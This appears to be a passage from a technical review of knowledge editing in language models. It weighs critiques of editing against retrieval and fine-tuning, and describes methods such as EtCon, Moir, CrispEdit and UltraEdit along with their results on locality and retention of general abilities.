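Pinter and Elhadad's other objections have held up better. Someone has to choose which facts to correct, and the choice can introduce bias. Nobody can test every fact that an edit might disturb, so damage to obscure subjects is likely to go unnoticed. The very low locality scores on CounterFact, in models that still do well on general benchmarks, fit this concern.

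An edit should also change the facts that follow from it. If an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should treat him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. Keeping a large set of facts consistent in this way is computationally hard even for systems built on formal logic, so Pinter and Elhadad expect editing to do it only approximately. The weak results on multi-step questions support this expectation.

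They prefer retrieval, where correcting a fact means updating a database and the system can cite its source. They concede that retrieval can fail when a model's memory conflicts with the retrieved text, the problem LightEdit is meant to fix. They accept editing for interpretability research and robustness checks.

Most of this critique also applies to fine-tuning, which puts facts into the weights too. Gangadhar and Stratos matched MEMIT by fine-tuning with a standard training objective and extra data, and Yang and colleagues traced much of fine-tuning's poor record to how researchers had run it. These results remove the main reason for choosing a locate-then-edit method if an operator has already decided to change the weights, but they don't show that changing the weights was the right decision.

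### Fine-tuning with explicit protection

The division between editors and fine-tuning is also becoming less clear. KLOD and CrispEdit train by ordinary gradient descent but explicitly protect the model's existing behavior. Among the dedicated editors, UltraEdit builds its update from ordinary gradients, and ALOE trains its write vectors by gradient descent.

*EtCon* (2025) combines the approaches in two stages. Localized supervised fine-tuning first stores the new fact in the weights, and reinforcement learning then trains the model to use it when writing freely. The second stage addresses cases where a model has stored the new answer but doesn't give it, as when the DeepSeek model reasoned its way from Dagobert back to Clovis I.

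In this view, the part of dedicated editors worth keeping is their protection of existing knowledge, which doesn't depend on labeled subjects or a formula for the weight change. *Moir* attributes the loss of general abilities in earlier editors to the text sample that defines what they should preserve. After 20,000 edits, its own method kept accuracy on GSM8K at 79.9%, while versions that relied on Wikipedia text fell to 10.9%. CrispEdit also depends on a text sample, so the choice of sample could matter for fine-tuning too.
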